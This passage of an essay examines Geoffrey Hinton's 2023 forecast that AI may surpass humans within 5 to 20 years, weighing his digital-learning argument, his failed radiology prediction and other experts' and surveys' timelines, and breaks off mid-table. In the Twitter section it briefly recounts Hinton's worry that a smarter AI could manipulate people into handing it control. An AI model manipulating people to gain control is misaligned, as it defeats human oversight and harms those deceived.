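But the number of bits sent is a poor measure of what the receiver learns. Lin, Han, Mao and colleagues (2017) reported in *Deep Gradient Compression* that 99.9% of what the copies exchange is redundant, and that the copies could send up to 600 times less data without losing accuracy. The advantage would still be very large after that reduction, because a trillion bits would become 17 million sentences, more than a year of continuous talk.

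Sentences also teach more per bit than weight updates do. Each update captures only a little from raw examples, and a network may need thousands of updates to learn one fact. Someone who hears that a mushroom is poisonous learns the result of other people's experience in a few words, and a book can give the same words to millions of readers. Language models learned nearly everything they know from what people wrote. Hinton acknowledged this at EmTech, where he said that digital intelligence had been absorbing everything people ever wrote "in a fairly slow way". Copies of a model can divide up the reading and pool what they learn, but people still had to find things out and write them down.

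### A thousand times the knowledge

Hinton made another comparison at EmTech. A large language model has about a trillion connections and a person has about 100 trillion, but GPT-4 probably knows a thousand times as much as a person. Taken literally, this gives

knowledge per connection, model compared with person = 1,000 ÷ (1 trillion ÷ 100 trillion) = 100,000

He thought this might be because backpropagation is a "much, much better learning algorithm than what we've got".

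OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, so the figure of a trillion weights is a guess. With half a trillion weights the ratio would be 200,000, and with two trillion it would be 50,000. The factor of a thousand is more doubtful because nobody had measured it. Hinton told MIT Technology Review the same week that GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person, and in his MIT abstract that November he wrote that chatbots learn thousands of times more.

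Two studies of memory offer a rough check on Hinton's figure of a thousand. The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986) that an adult's long-term memory holds about a billion bits, based on experiments measuring how much people take in and forget. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models on random data and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds at larger sizes, a model with a trillion weights could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 3,600 times Landauer's estimate for a person. The two studies measured different things, and a model does not fill its capacity with useful facts, but Hinton's figure could be about right.

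His explanation for it is less convincing. *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer, Kinney and colleagues, 2015) reported 26 distinguishable sizes of synapses, the connections between neurons, in a rat's hippocampus. That is enough to store about 4.7 bits per synapse, so a synapse may be able to hold slightly more information than a weight. If people know so little per connection, they must be leaving most of that capacity unused or using it for things that a count of facts mostly leaves out, such as seeing, moving and recognizing faces.

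A weight and a synapse may not be comparable units. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) reports that a network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the behaviour of one detailed simulated neuron. Dividing by the number of synapses therefore treats the brain's basic parts as simpler than they are.

Hinton himself has since given a better explanation, telling Tyson in the February 2026 transcript that models are "solving a slightly different problem from us". A person has 100 trillion connections but lives for only two or three billion seconds, or tens of thousands of connections per second of life. The models have few connections and an enormous amount of experience. The largest version of Llama 3, a 2024 model whose size Meta did publish, had 405 billion weights and trained on 15.6 trillion fragments of text, nearly 40 per weight.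 Hinton said backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of knowledge into few connections, while a brain has to get as much as it can out of each experience.

This explanation weakens the conclusion he drew in 2023. A system with connections to spare doesn't need to store much knowledge in each one, so low knowledge per connection doesn't show that its learning method is poor. The brain is short of experience, so a fair test of its method would measure how much it learns from a given amount of experience.

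### How much a child has to hear

People do far better than language models on that test. Warstadt, Mueller, Choshen and colleagues (2023), who organized the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on small amounts of text, estimate that a child hears under 100 million words by age 13. Llama 3 was trained on roughly 12 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many. By coincidence, Hinton's figures give the models an advantage of about the same factor per connection, but here the factor favours the child. A child learns to speak well from a tiny fraction of the text, though the comparison is a little unfair to the model, which learned many languages and far more facts than any 13-year-old knows.

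One of Hinton's answers to this objection, from his May 2023 interview with MIT Technology Review, was that it fails once a model has been trained. A large language model can then pick up a new task very quickly from a few examples, and an adult who learns fast also draws on years of earlier learning. The comparison between adults and trained models is fair, but it doesn't explain why the model needed so much more text for its earlier learning. A model also loses what it picks up from examples in a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone trains it again.

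His more recent answer is that models can produce their own data. Early Go programs copied the moves of human experts and could not get much better than them. Later versions generated as many games as they needed by playing against themselves. Hinton told Tyson that language models could do something similar by reasoning about what they already believe. If a model's beliefs imply a conclusion that it rejects, the inconsistency reveals a mistake that the model can learn from without outside text.

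The two cases differ because the rules of Go settle who has won, whereas an inconsistency shows only that one of several beliefs is wrong, not which one. The approach should work best where answers can be checked, as in mathematics and programming, and there the evidence from 2025 supports Hinton. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that improved by attempting problems and receiving rewards for correct answers, with no human solutions to copy. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%. However, the model had already trained on a vast amount of human text, so it still used more data than a child does.

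In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha, Liang and Hashimoto (2025) studied how well a model could do with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing power. By combining several models and discouraging them from memorizing, they matched their standard method with about a fifth of the data. Computing power can evidently replace some data, but a factor of five is small compared with 100,000.

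Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, argues that counting only words understates how much data a child learns from. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two optic nerves together carry 20 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes, some 50 times the text used to train the largest language models. In later talks he used a rate of two million bytes a second, which made the child's total roughly equal to the models'.

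This helps Hinton in one respect, because it weakens the claim that brains are mysteriously efficient. LeCun concludes instead that models trained on text miss most of what there is to learn about the physical world. He told Rothman that any teenager can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while self-driving cars need hundreds of thousands of hours of training. Hinton partly agrees, saying in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* that a machine could in principle think without any sensory experience, but that in practice an intelligent system is much easier to build if it has some.

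LeCun, however, objects to relying on text, not to digital hardware. In 2025 his group at Meta published *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes, Fan and colleagues), a network that learned from more than a million hours of video. After under 62 hours of further training on recordings of robots, it could plan how a robot arm would pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. The researchers trained it with backpropagation on ordinary digital chips. It needed about 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, but many copies of the network could divide the video among them.

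### Survival and its price

The claim that digital knowledge survives its hardware is the least controversial part of the argument. Someone could save a model's weights, destroy every computer it ran on and later bring it back on new machines that run the same instructions. Speaking to Tyson about resurrection, Hinton said "We can actually do it", though only for digital intelligences. When a person dies, the knowledge stored in the strengths of their brain's connections is lost, except for what they taught or wrote down.

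It is less clear why survival should make an intelligence better. A library also outlives its authors, but that doesn't make it intelligent. Survival helps because a new model can start from the previous one's weights, whereas each child has to start learning from the beginning. But companies often train new models from scratch because they have changed the design.

Some researchers think mortality could be an advantage. *Mortal Computation* (2023) argues that human-level AI may have to be mortal, with its processing inseparable from the body that carries it out, as in living things. This is a proposal, and no mortal computer has yet come close to matching the digital models. Hinton is a little open to the idea. He told Tyson that an AI might need experiences like ours, perhaps including mortality, to create things very meaningful to us.

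Hinton concedes in his abstracts that digital computers need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing. He told the EmTech audience that, for those reasons, digital intelligence could not have evolved directly, so biological intelligence had to come first and build it. According to notes on his 2025 talk in Toronto, *Frontiers of AI*, he concluded that digital computation is preferable if energy is available.

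Copying also makes the energy used in training look smaller. A 30-watt brain uses about 5,300 kilowatt-hours in its first 20 years. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson et al., 2021) estimates that training GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's model, used 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 245 such brains over the same period. That is a lot of electricity for one mind, but it is little per copy if the trained model runs as thousands of copies, although each copy also needs power to run. Later models have used far more electricity to train, and Hinton's condition about energy may limit how many of them companies can train.

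### From "better" to "soon"

Part of the argument survives the objections. Digital copies can pool what they learn in a way that people cannot, and nothing about the hardware prevents them from acquiring more knowledge than any person, so digital minds could plausibly surpass ours. The claim that backpropagation is a better learning method than the brain's is much weaker, and Hinton now says that the two solve different problems.

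None of this supports the word "soon" in his abstract. The advantages he describes are permanent features of digital computers. In 1986, when he, Rumelhart and Williams published their paper on backpropagation, anyone could have averaged the weight changes of two identical networks and saved the weights on a disk. The argument was as valid then as in 2023, yet human-level AI was still far off, so the argument can't show that it was close in 2023.

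The argument could still shorten a forecast by removing a reason for delay. If human-level AI had to wait until someone discovered how the brain learns, it might be many decades away. Once Hinton decided that the existing method was at least as good as the brain's, he no longer needed to allow time for that discovery. But this reasoning holds only if the existing method is sufficient for everything people can do, including the physical skills LeCun has in mind. An advantage in sharing knowledge doesn't show that it is, or how quickly the remaining gaps will close.

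Hinton told TIME in 2023 that digital intelligence was "just not scaled up quite as big" as the brain, and the magazine calculated that AI systems could reach 100 trillion connections in under five years. If human-level AI depended on matching the brain's size, that would put it before the end of 2028. But in February 2026 Hinton was still telling Tyson that even big language models had only about a trillion connections, "like 1% of your connections". By his figures, the models had come no closer to the brain's size in three years, even though they had improved enormously. The number of connections was therefore a poor guide to how close they were to human-level intelligence.

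Hinton gave Tyson an analogy for why dates are hard to predict. On a clear night, a car twice as far away looks a quarter as bright, so drivers can judge roughly how far they can see. Fog removes a fixed fraction of the light with every yard. If 1% of a car's light gets through 100 yards of fog, only 0.01% gets through 200, and a car that was easy to see disappears. Hinton thinks exponential progress limits prediction in the same way, so people can predict a few years ahead but are "completely hopeless" at ten. Tyson pointed out that this assumes the exponential growth will continue, and Hinton conceded the point.

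## How much his revision tells us about the date

Hinton told Tyson that people are hopeless at predicting AI ten years ahead. If he is right, his own forecast, which runs to 20 years, deserves caution. Most people can't judge a neural network for themselves, so they have to rely on experts. Hinton knows the technology as well as anyone, and he gave up a view he had held for decades, arguably against his own interest. Those are good reasons to take him seriously, but they don't show that he is good at predicting *when* things will happen, which is a separate skill.

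### What his change of mind is worth

Hinton's knowledge helps most in interpreting what the models do. But nearly all the evidence he cited in 2023 was public, so someone who had already shortened their own forecast after trying GPT-4 should not shorten it again by the same amount on hearing that GPT-4 impressed Hinton.

Part of his 2023 argument was also several years old. In his interview with Robinson, which dates from about the start of 2017, he said that the learning rule of artificial networks might be better than the brain's, and that a trillion weights might then be enough to exceed a brain with a thousand trillion. (He later put the brain's total at 100 trillion.) In 2023 he gave much the same comparison as a reason for alarm, but in the earlier interview he raised it only as a possibility, and he still thought it would probably be "quite a long time" before anyone needed to worry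 about machines taking over. The argument alone had not shortened his forecast, so the performance of the new models was probably the main reason he shortened it.

People tend to believe someone who speaks against their own interest. Hinton told the Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, which is hard for a scientist to say. But he was retiring anyway, and warning that neural networks may overtake humanity also makes his work on them seem more important.

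The same expert also made both forecasts, and at least one must be wrong. If the 2023 forecast is right, Hinton's expertise did not prevent him from being wrong about his own field for most of his career. News coverage also favours people who change their minds. Thousands of researchers tried ChatGPT that winter, and those who still expected human-level AI to take 40 years got little coverage.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 25% chance that AI will overtake people by 2043. How far Hinton's revision should change that estimate depends on how much more likely he was to revise his forecast if AI really is that close than if it isn't. Fluent chatbots might well have led him to revise it either way, because he had thought such programs inferior to brains. If, for illustration, the probability of his revising was 80% with AI close and 40% with AI far off, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds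 then rise from 1:3 to 2:3, and the 25% becomes 40%.

### How experts' forecasts have fared

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, had much the same standing as Hinton, having also won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, in his case for economics. In 1965 he wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man can do, a forecast that The Next Web includes in its collection. In 1958 he and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were right that a machine would win, but it took 39 years, about four times as long as they predicted.

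Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to*, analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They could not tell the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. The predictions most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Experts in other fields have done little better. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed 284 experts on politics and economics for about two decades. Many barely beat simple rules such as assuming nothing would change, and those the media consulted most tended to be less accurate.

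People with proven forecasting records have, like specialists, often done badly at predicting AI progress. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* that professional forecasters had expected the best model to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022, but it scored 50%. That same year, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with outstanding records on other questions, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and the specialists put it at 8.6%. AI models reached that standard in July 2025.

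AI researchers have made similar mistakes about language. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, by Grace and colleagues, reports a 2016 survey in which the median estimate for when AI could write a good high-school essay was 2026, but ChatGPT could do this in 2022.

The pioneers expected human-level AI far too soon, but recent forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would progress on particular tests. Hinton's revision corrects the more recent error. Whether it overcorrects depends on how closely success on tests matches success in real-world use. His best-known prediction before 2023 failed because the first did not lead to the second.

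### The radiology prediction

In 2016, at a machine learning conference in Toronto, Hinton compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but not yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said. He thought it "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He then added, "It might be ten years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already." Inside Story prints this hedge, but many retellings omit it. The five years ended in 2021 and the ten in 2026.

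The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, remembers the "extraordinary confidence" of the statement. Bengio and another leading AI researcher, Richard Sutton, were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected. The video shows Sutton nodding, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. Gans found the argument compelling. He distinguishes Hinton's prediction that AI would take over the diagnosis of images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice to stop training radiologists, which depended on much outside it.

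The advice was bad. An economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) says the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. They earned $571,000 on average in 2025, 9% more than the year before. In May 2026, 7,469 posts were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days. The Decoder reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading US hospital group, had about 260 radiologists in 2016 and more than 400 in 2025. It had also adopted more than 250 AI models for radiology by then. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that government statisticians expect employment in the field to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

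Hinton's remark may have made the shortage slightly worse. In 2024, a trainee radiologist wrote in The New Republic that at least a few people they knew had chosen other careers because of such predictions, and that some centres had months-long backlogs. The trainee's workstation had one rudimentary AI program.

Hinton's prediction about images was more accurate, at least in tests. According to Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three quarters of all medical AI devices. Knowable Magazine even says Hinton was right about AI matching or exceeding doctors' performance.

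That is too generous, because these models do much less than a radiologist reading a scan. Most look for one finding in one kind of image, so covering even a modest part of a day's work would take dozens of them. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from another hospital, and developers often don't check for this. Of the models cleared in 2024 whose makers gave the number of test sites, 38% were tested at only one hospital. A radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistook surgical staples for bleeding.

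Hinton could have known in 2016 that good test results might not carry over to hospitals. In the 1990s, trials suggested that earlier software helped radiologists find breast cancer on X-rays. Medicare, the US government health insurer, began paying extra for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of US breast X-rays. But a study of 430,000 X-rays found that clinics using the software ordered 20% more biopsies and did not detect more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payments in 2018.

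Even a model that read every scan perfectly would not replace a radiologist. In a 2012 study of three hospitals, staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on tasks such as supervising examinations, talking to other doctors and teaching. Faster reading also leads doctors to order more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year, and no one lost their job. Americans' use of imaging rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals there made the same switch.

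Insurance rules also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading, and many malpractice policies exclude diagnoses made by software alone. Hospitals would need radiologists' signatures even if the models were better than radiologists, so the number of radiologists employed is a poor measure of what AI can do. This makes Hinton's prediction somewhat less wrong than the employment figures suggest, but his advice to stop training radiologists was about employment.

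### What he conceded

Hinton has accepted much of this. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) quotes an email in which he said he had spoken too broadly and had not made clear that he meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Hinton went further in June 2026, calling his radiology prediction "a bad prediction" in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He had not considered that cheaper readings would lead to more scans. He also hadn't known enough about the job, because his model of a radiologist was a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and only read scans. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and said he had been "way early".

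In the same interview he played the statement down as "just a lecture at a hospital". The famous recording is from the conference, but he may be thinking of another occasion. In Siddhartha Mukherjee's New Yorker article *A.I. Versus M.D.* (2017), he mentions saying the same thing at a hospital, where it was poorly received. He also told Mukherjee that radiologists would move from work that "a highly trained pigeon" could do to more cognitive work. That is close to his present position, so he didn't invent the milder version after the prediction failed.

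Hinton's defence that he was wrong only about timing is fair, but it does little to support his 2023 forecast, which was itself a change in timing. A prediction of direction without a date also can't be proved wrong. According to The New Republic, Hinton said in 2023 that AI would match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years, which moves the deadline to between 2033 and 2038.

The failure has limited bearing on human-level AI. Gans compares radiologists to a canary in a coal mine. Their job looked unusually exposed to AI, so their survival should make people in other jobs more confident. Christoph Herpfer, the economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, draws a similar lesson, provided AI does not make a "quantum leap" to AGI. Hinton's later forecast is about a machine that matches people at most mental tasks. Unlike a machine that can find a lung nodule, it would not leave the rest of the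 radiologist's work to a person.

### His other predictions

Radiology gets most of the attention, but Hinton made other predictions in those years that can be checked.

| Made | Prediction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | A system that watches a YouTube video and tells what happened | 2019 | Basic captions by then, long videos by 2024: too early |
| 2015 | Computers with "common sense" | 2025 | Largely true, with lapses |
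| 2016 | Deep learning better than radiologists | 2021, perhaps 2026 | True of some findings in tests, not of the job: too early |
| About 2017 | Networks with a trillion weights | About 2022 | True in 2021 |
| About 2017 | A possibly "very long time" until computers understand jokes as well as people | None | Good explanations of some jokes by 2022: probably too late |

The video prediction comes from a Reddit question-and-answer session summarized in KDnuggets' *Geoffrey Hinton talks about Deep Learning, Google and Everything* (2014). Hinton said he would be "disappointed" if no such system existed in five years, so he was expressing a hope as much as a forecast. By 2019 researchers had programs that could write a sentence or two about a short clip. In February 2024, over nine years after the prediction, Google showed its Gemini 1.5 model answering questions about the plot of a 44-minute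 silent film, which is much closer to what he described.

His predictions about language were more accurate. The Guardian's *Google a step closer to developing machines with human-like intelligence* (2015) reported his prediction that computers would have common sense within a decade. Google was working on representing thoughts as lists of numbers, and he expected this to lead to logic, natural conversation and "even flirtation", according to Android Authority (2015). Chatbots could do all three to some degree by 2023, two years before his deadline. "Common sense" is vague enough that people can dispute whether they had it, and in the spring of 2025 GPT-4 was still giving wrong answers to a puzzle about how many sisters Sally has. But few people in 2015 expected ordinary conversation with a computer so soon, and this was probably his best forecast.

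The prediction of a trillion weights was the most precise, and it came true on time. Google's Switch Transformer, which Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer described in January 2021, had about 1.6 trillion, although it used only a small fraction of them for each word. Hinton had an advantage because he worked for Google. The remark about jokes came from the same interview, so he seems to have underestimated what future networks could do with language even though he predicted their size correctly.

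These examples are too few and too loosely worded to measure his accuracy. They also aren't a random sample, because people remember predictions that went badly wrong. But they do suggest that he errs in both directions. He predicted progress too early in video and medicine and too late with jokes, so a simple correction, such as adding ten years to his forecasts, wouldn't work.

His largest error was about the pace of the field as a whole. According to Rothman's New Yorker profile, he thought for much of his career that he was working on a project that might succeed a century later, after his death, and he did not anticipate how quickly neural networks would improve. He was right about neural networks when most of his colleagues thought them worthless. That is a much greater achievement than any dated forecast, but it too was a success in predicting what would work, not when.

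### Bengio, LeCun and two arguments on Twitter

Yoshua Bengio's view changed in almost the same way. He once said it wasn't plausible to know "how many years, how many decades" human-level AI would take, and The Next Web was still citing that remark as his view in May 2023. That July he told a United States Senate committee that he and other leading researchers now thought it could come within two decades, and possibly within a few years. In an August essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, he estimated 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. He had previously expected it to take decades to centuries.

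Bengio gave the same range as Hinton but made a stronger claim. He left only a 10% chance of being wrong, while Hinton offered his range "without much confidence". Their agreement adds some support, but less than two independent forecasts would, because they are old friends who were reacting to the same chatbots at the same time.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". But much of his forecast range for human-level AI falls within Hinton's. In October 2024 he wrote on X that it would take "several years if not a decade", and possibly much longer.

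Hinton and LeCun disagree more about how to reach human-level AI than about when. LeCun expects it to need systems that learn how the physical world works, and in September 2026 he was still calling language models "not a viable path" to it (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*). If he is right, the progress Hinton saw in chatbots won't lead to human-level AI, and the date depends on an invention that may take five years or thirty.

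LeCun has also made wrong predictions. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it from text. About a year later, chatbots were correctly answering questions about this example. One wrong example doesn't refute his general argument, any more than Hinton's error about radiology refutes Hinton's. But it shows that LeCun, the laureate who stayed sceptical, was no better at predicting what language models would learn.

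Two other researchers challenged Hinton on Twitter in the week he left Google. One was Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a designer of the ConceptARC puzzles. On 3 May she questioned whether AI researchers were the right people to ask when machines would become "smarter than people", and suggested asking cognitive scientists, "who actually know something about human intelligence". Hinton replied the next day, "I am a cognitive scientist."

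Hinton's retort was good and true, but it only established his credentials. Mitchell's objection was that a forecast of when machines will match human intelligence needs an account of what human intelligence is. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argued that researchers repeatedly mistake success at a narrow task for a step towards general intelligence and underestimate abilities people find effortless. Hinton's radiology prediction fits that description fairly well. He saw a machine getting good at a difficult perceptual skill and overlooked the parts of the job that seemed too ordinary to matter. But her argument doesn't include a date either, and cognitive scientists have no established record of predicting AI.

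The machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos wrote that most AI researchers thought the idea of AI ending human civilization was "baloney". Hinton answered that most people had long thought the earth was flat, and asked how Domingos planned to stop something much smarter than people from manipulating them into giving it control. Majority opinion is weak evidence, but the flat earth is a weak reply because most majorities are not that wrong. Domingos also seems to have misjudged the majority. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, the median answer for the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, which is low but higher than people usually give an idea they consider nonsense. The exchange was about danger, and neither man's argument is evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

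### Huang's attack and Hinton's reply

Nvidia's Jensen Huang attacked Hinton's record in September 2026, telling Ezra Klein, "All of his predictions have been wrong. Enough predictions" (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He was objecting mainly to Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific," he added (Geo News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning*). Earlier that year, he had used radiology as his example of how such predictions go wrong, The Decoder reports in an article on Huang. He argued that reading scans is one task in a radiologist's job, and that the job's purpose is to diagnose disease.

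Huang was right that Hinton's radiology prediction failed, but not that all his predictions did. Models reached a trillion weights when Hinton expected, and people could converse with computers sooner than he expected. Huang made a prediction himself the same month, telling CBS News that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, which claims more certainty than anything Hinton has said about extinction. Nvidia was then worth $5.3 trillion, and Hinton told NDTV Profit that Huang had a large financial interest in not slowing AI down. That interest is a reason to check Huang's argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

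Hinton gave his main reply to the Guardian in October. Common Dreams reports that he said he was trying to convey "a really serious possibility of something happening" rather than predict a specific event. In the version of the interview published by the Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika, he adds that perhaps nobody knows exactly how serious the risk is, only that it is serious.

The reply works for the risk of extinction. An estimate of a 10% risk is not proved false when the event does not happen. But almost nothing could show such an estimate to be wrong. Weather forecasters can check how often it rained on days when they gave a 10% chance of rain, but there is only one human species to observe.

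The reply does not cover the rest of what Hinton says. Both "5 to 20 years" and his prediction about radiologists were forecasts of an event with a date. He went on making such forecasts after the exchange with Huang. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI* reported in November that he had told the Guardian a "Chernobyl-type" AI event would happen either at the end of 2026 or in 2027. He meant something on the scale of an attack that causes a massive power failure or paralyses the financial system for a week. This prediction is definite and will be easy to check by the end of 2027.

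### What groups of forecasters expect

Averaging many forecasts cancels some individual errors, but not mistakes that everyone shares. The largest surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The table compares that survey with later ones. Each date is the year by which the group as a whole gives a 50% chance of human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100.

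| Forecasters | When asked | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | Late 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | Every task, as above | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
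| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | As above | 2047 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |

Like Hinton, the researchers surveyed in late 2023 had shortened their forecast. Their estimate had moved from about 2060 to 2047 since the same survey a year earlier, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. They still expected a longer wait than Hinton, who gave even odds by 2044 in his Romanes Lecture. The gap was only three years, but their milestone is more demanding than "smarter than people" because it includes physical work and cost.

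The researchers' forecasts were 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for machines that can do every job. Jobs consist of tasks, so the first ability presumably implies the second. The gap of nearly 70 years shows how loosely people hold these views, and a forecast that changes this much with the wording of the question is a poor guide to a window of 15 years.

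The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives later dates than most headlines from that year suggest. The institute set a high bar for AGI, which had to outperform 90% of professionals in each occupation. The typical expert also saw only an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so the chance by 2050 is roughly 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%. But the institute says recent test results suggest its typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

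Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has much earlier dates and more specific definitions. Its "weakly general" system must pass a Turing test (conversing so that judges can't tell it from a person), do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The "first general" system must also pass a harder conversation test and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. A machine could do all this without matching people at most mental tasks.

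People who forecast AI for a living also change their dates by years at a time. The well-known forecast with the earliest date came from the AI Futures Project, a small group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Its scenario *AI 2027* (2025) had AI far surpassing people by the end of 2027, although its writers' own middle estimates were somewhat later. In December 2025 the group revised its model and moved its estimate for the full automation of programming back by about three years. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead then estimated that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

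Hinton's range of 2028 to 2043 therefore falls in the middle of these forecasts. It overlaps with those from Metaculus and the later AI Impacts survey, and it ends a few years before the Forecasting Research Institute's middle dates.

### The forecast after three and a half years

The range in Hinton's tweet starts in May 2028, so nothing that had happened by late 2026 could confirm or refute it. The absence of human-level AI so far is almost no evidence against him. He gave even odds that AI would overtake people within 20 years of early 2024. If we assume for simplicity that the chance is the same every year, it is about 3.4% a year, which gives only a 9% chance that this would have happened by November 2026.

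The pace of progress is more informative. METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures how long tasks take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a figure of about three and a half minutes for GPT-4. By the spring of 2026, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, the longest METR thinks its tasks can reliably measure. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve without instructions, the best score rose from 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% that September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved the September score, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

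Language models did not stall after Hinton revised his forecast in 2023, which favours the new forecast over the old one. This also favours every other forecast that assumed fast progress, including those with much earlier dates, so it is little help in judging when in his 15-year window human-level AI might arrive.

Long software tasks and puzzles also do not cover most of what people do with their minds. CheXNet beat a panel of radiologists at finding pneumonia in 2017, and nine years later American hospitals had thousands of vacancies for radiologists. The comparison is imperfect because CheXNet could do only one thing, while a single language model can now write software, solve olympiad problems and explain a scan. Still, anyone who took that result to mark the end of radiology would have been wrong by at least nine years, more than half the length of Hinton's window.

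## How much the episode counted in public debate

Hinton's forecast could influence people whether or not it was good evidence of when human-level AI would arrive. His departure may have drawn press attention to the risks of AI, changed public opinion, changed other researchers' minds or led governments to act, and any of these could have happened without the others. The evidence is good for press attention but much weaker for the other effects, mainly because several other big AI stories broke within the same few weeks.

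### Press attention

Warnings about AI were already common when Hinton left Google. The Associated Press article *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) called sounding the alarm "a popular pastime in the ChatGPT era" and named Elon Musk, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Henry Kissinger among those doing it. But it reported that insiders' concerns were attracting particular attention, and gave Hinton as its example.

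That is a reporter's judgement, not a count of articles, but the number of interviews supports it. Within nine days of the Times article, Hinton had also given interviews to the BBC, MIT Technology Review, CNN, The Spectator and PBS. He had said much of the same on CBS in March, while still at Google, so a good part of the attention in May must have come from his resignation.

In November 2026, the Hungarian site Portfolio (*Vérfagyasztó figyelmeztetés a Nobel-díjas tudóstól*, 2026) and the Romanian broadcaster ProTV (Știrile ProTV, *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*) were still telling readers that Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI.

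The public was already discussing AI before Hinton's departure from Google became known. In April 2023, Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy until that February, told the Associated Press that "the chatbot moment" had made AI a subject of national and international conversation, no longer only among experts.

His announcement came in the middle of an eleven-week run of AI news:

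| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 March | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
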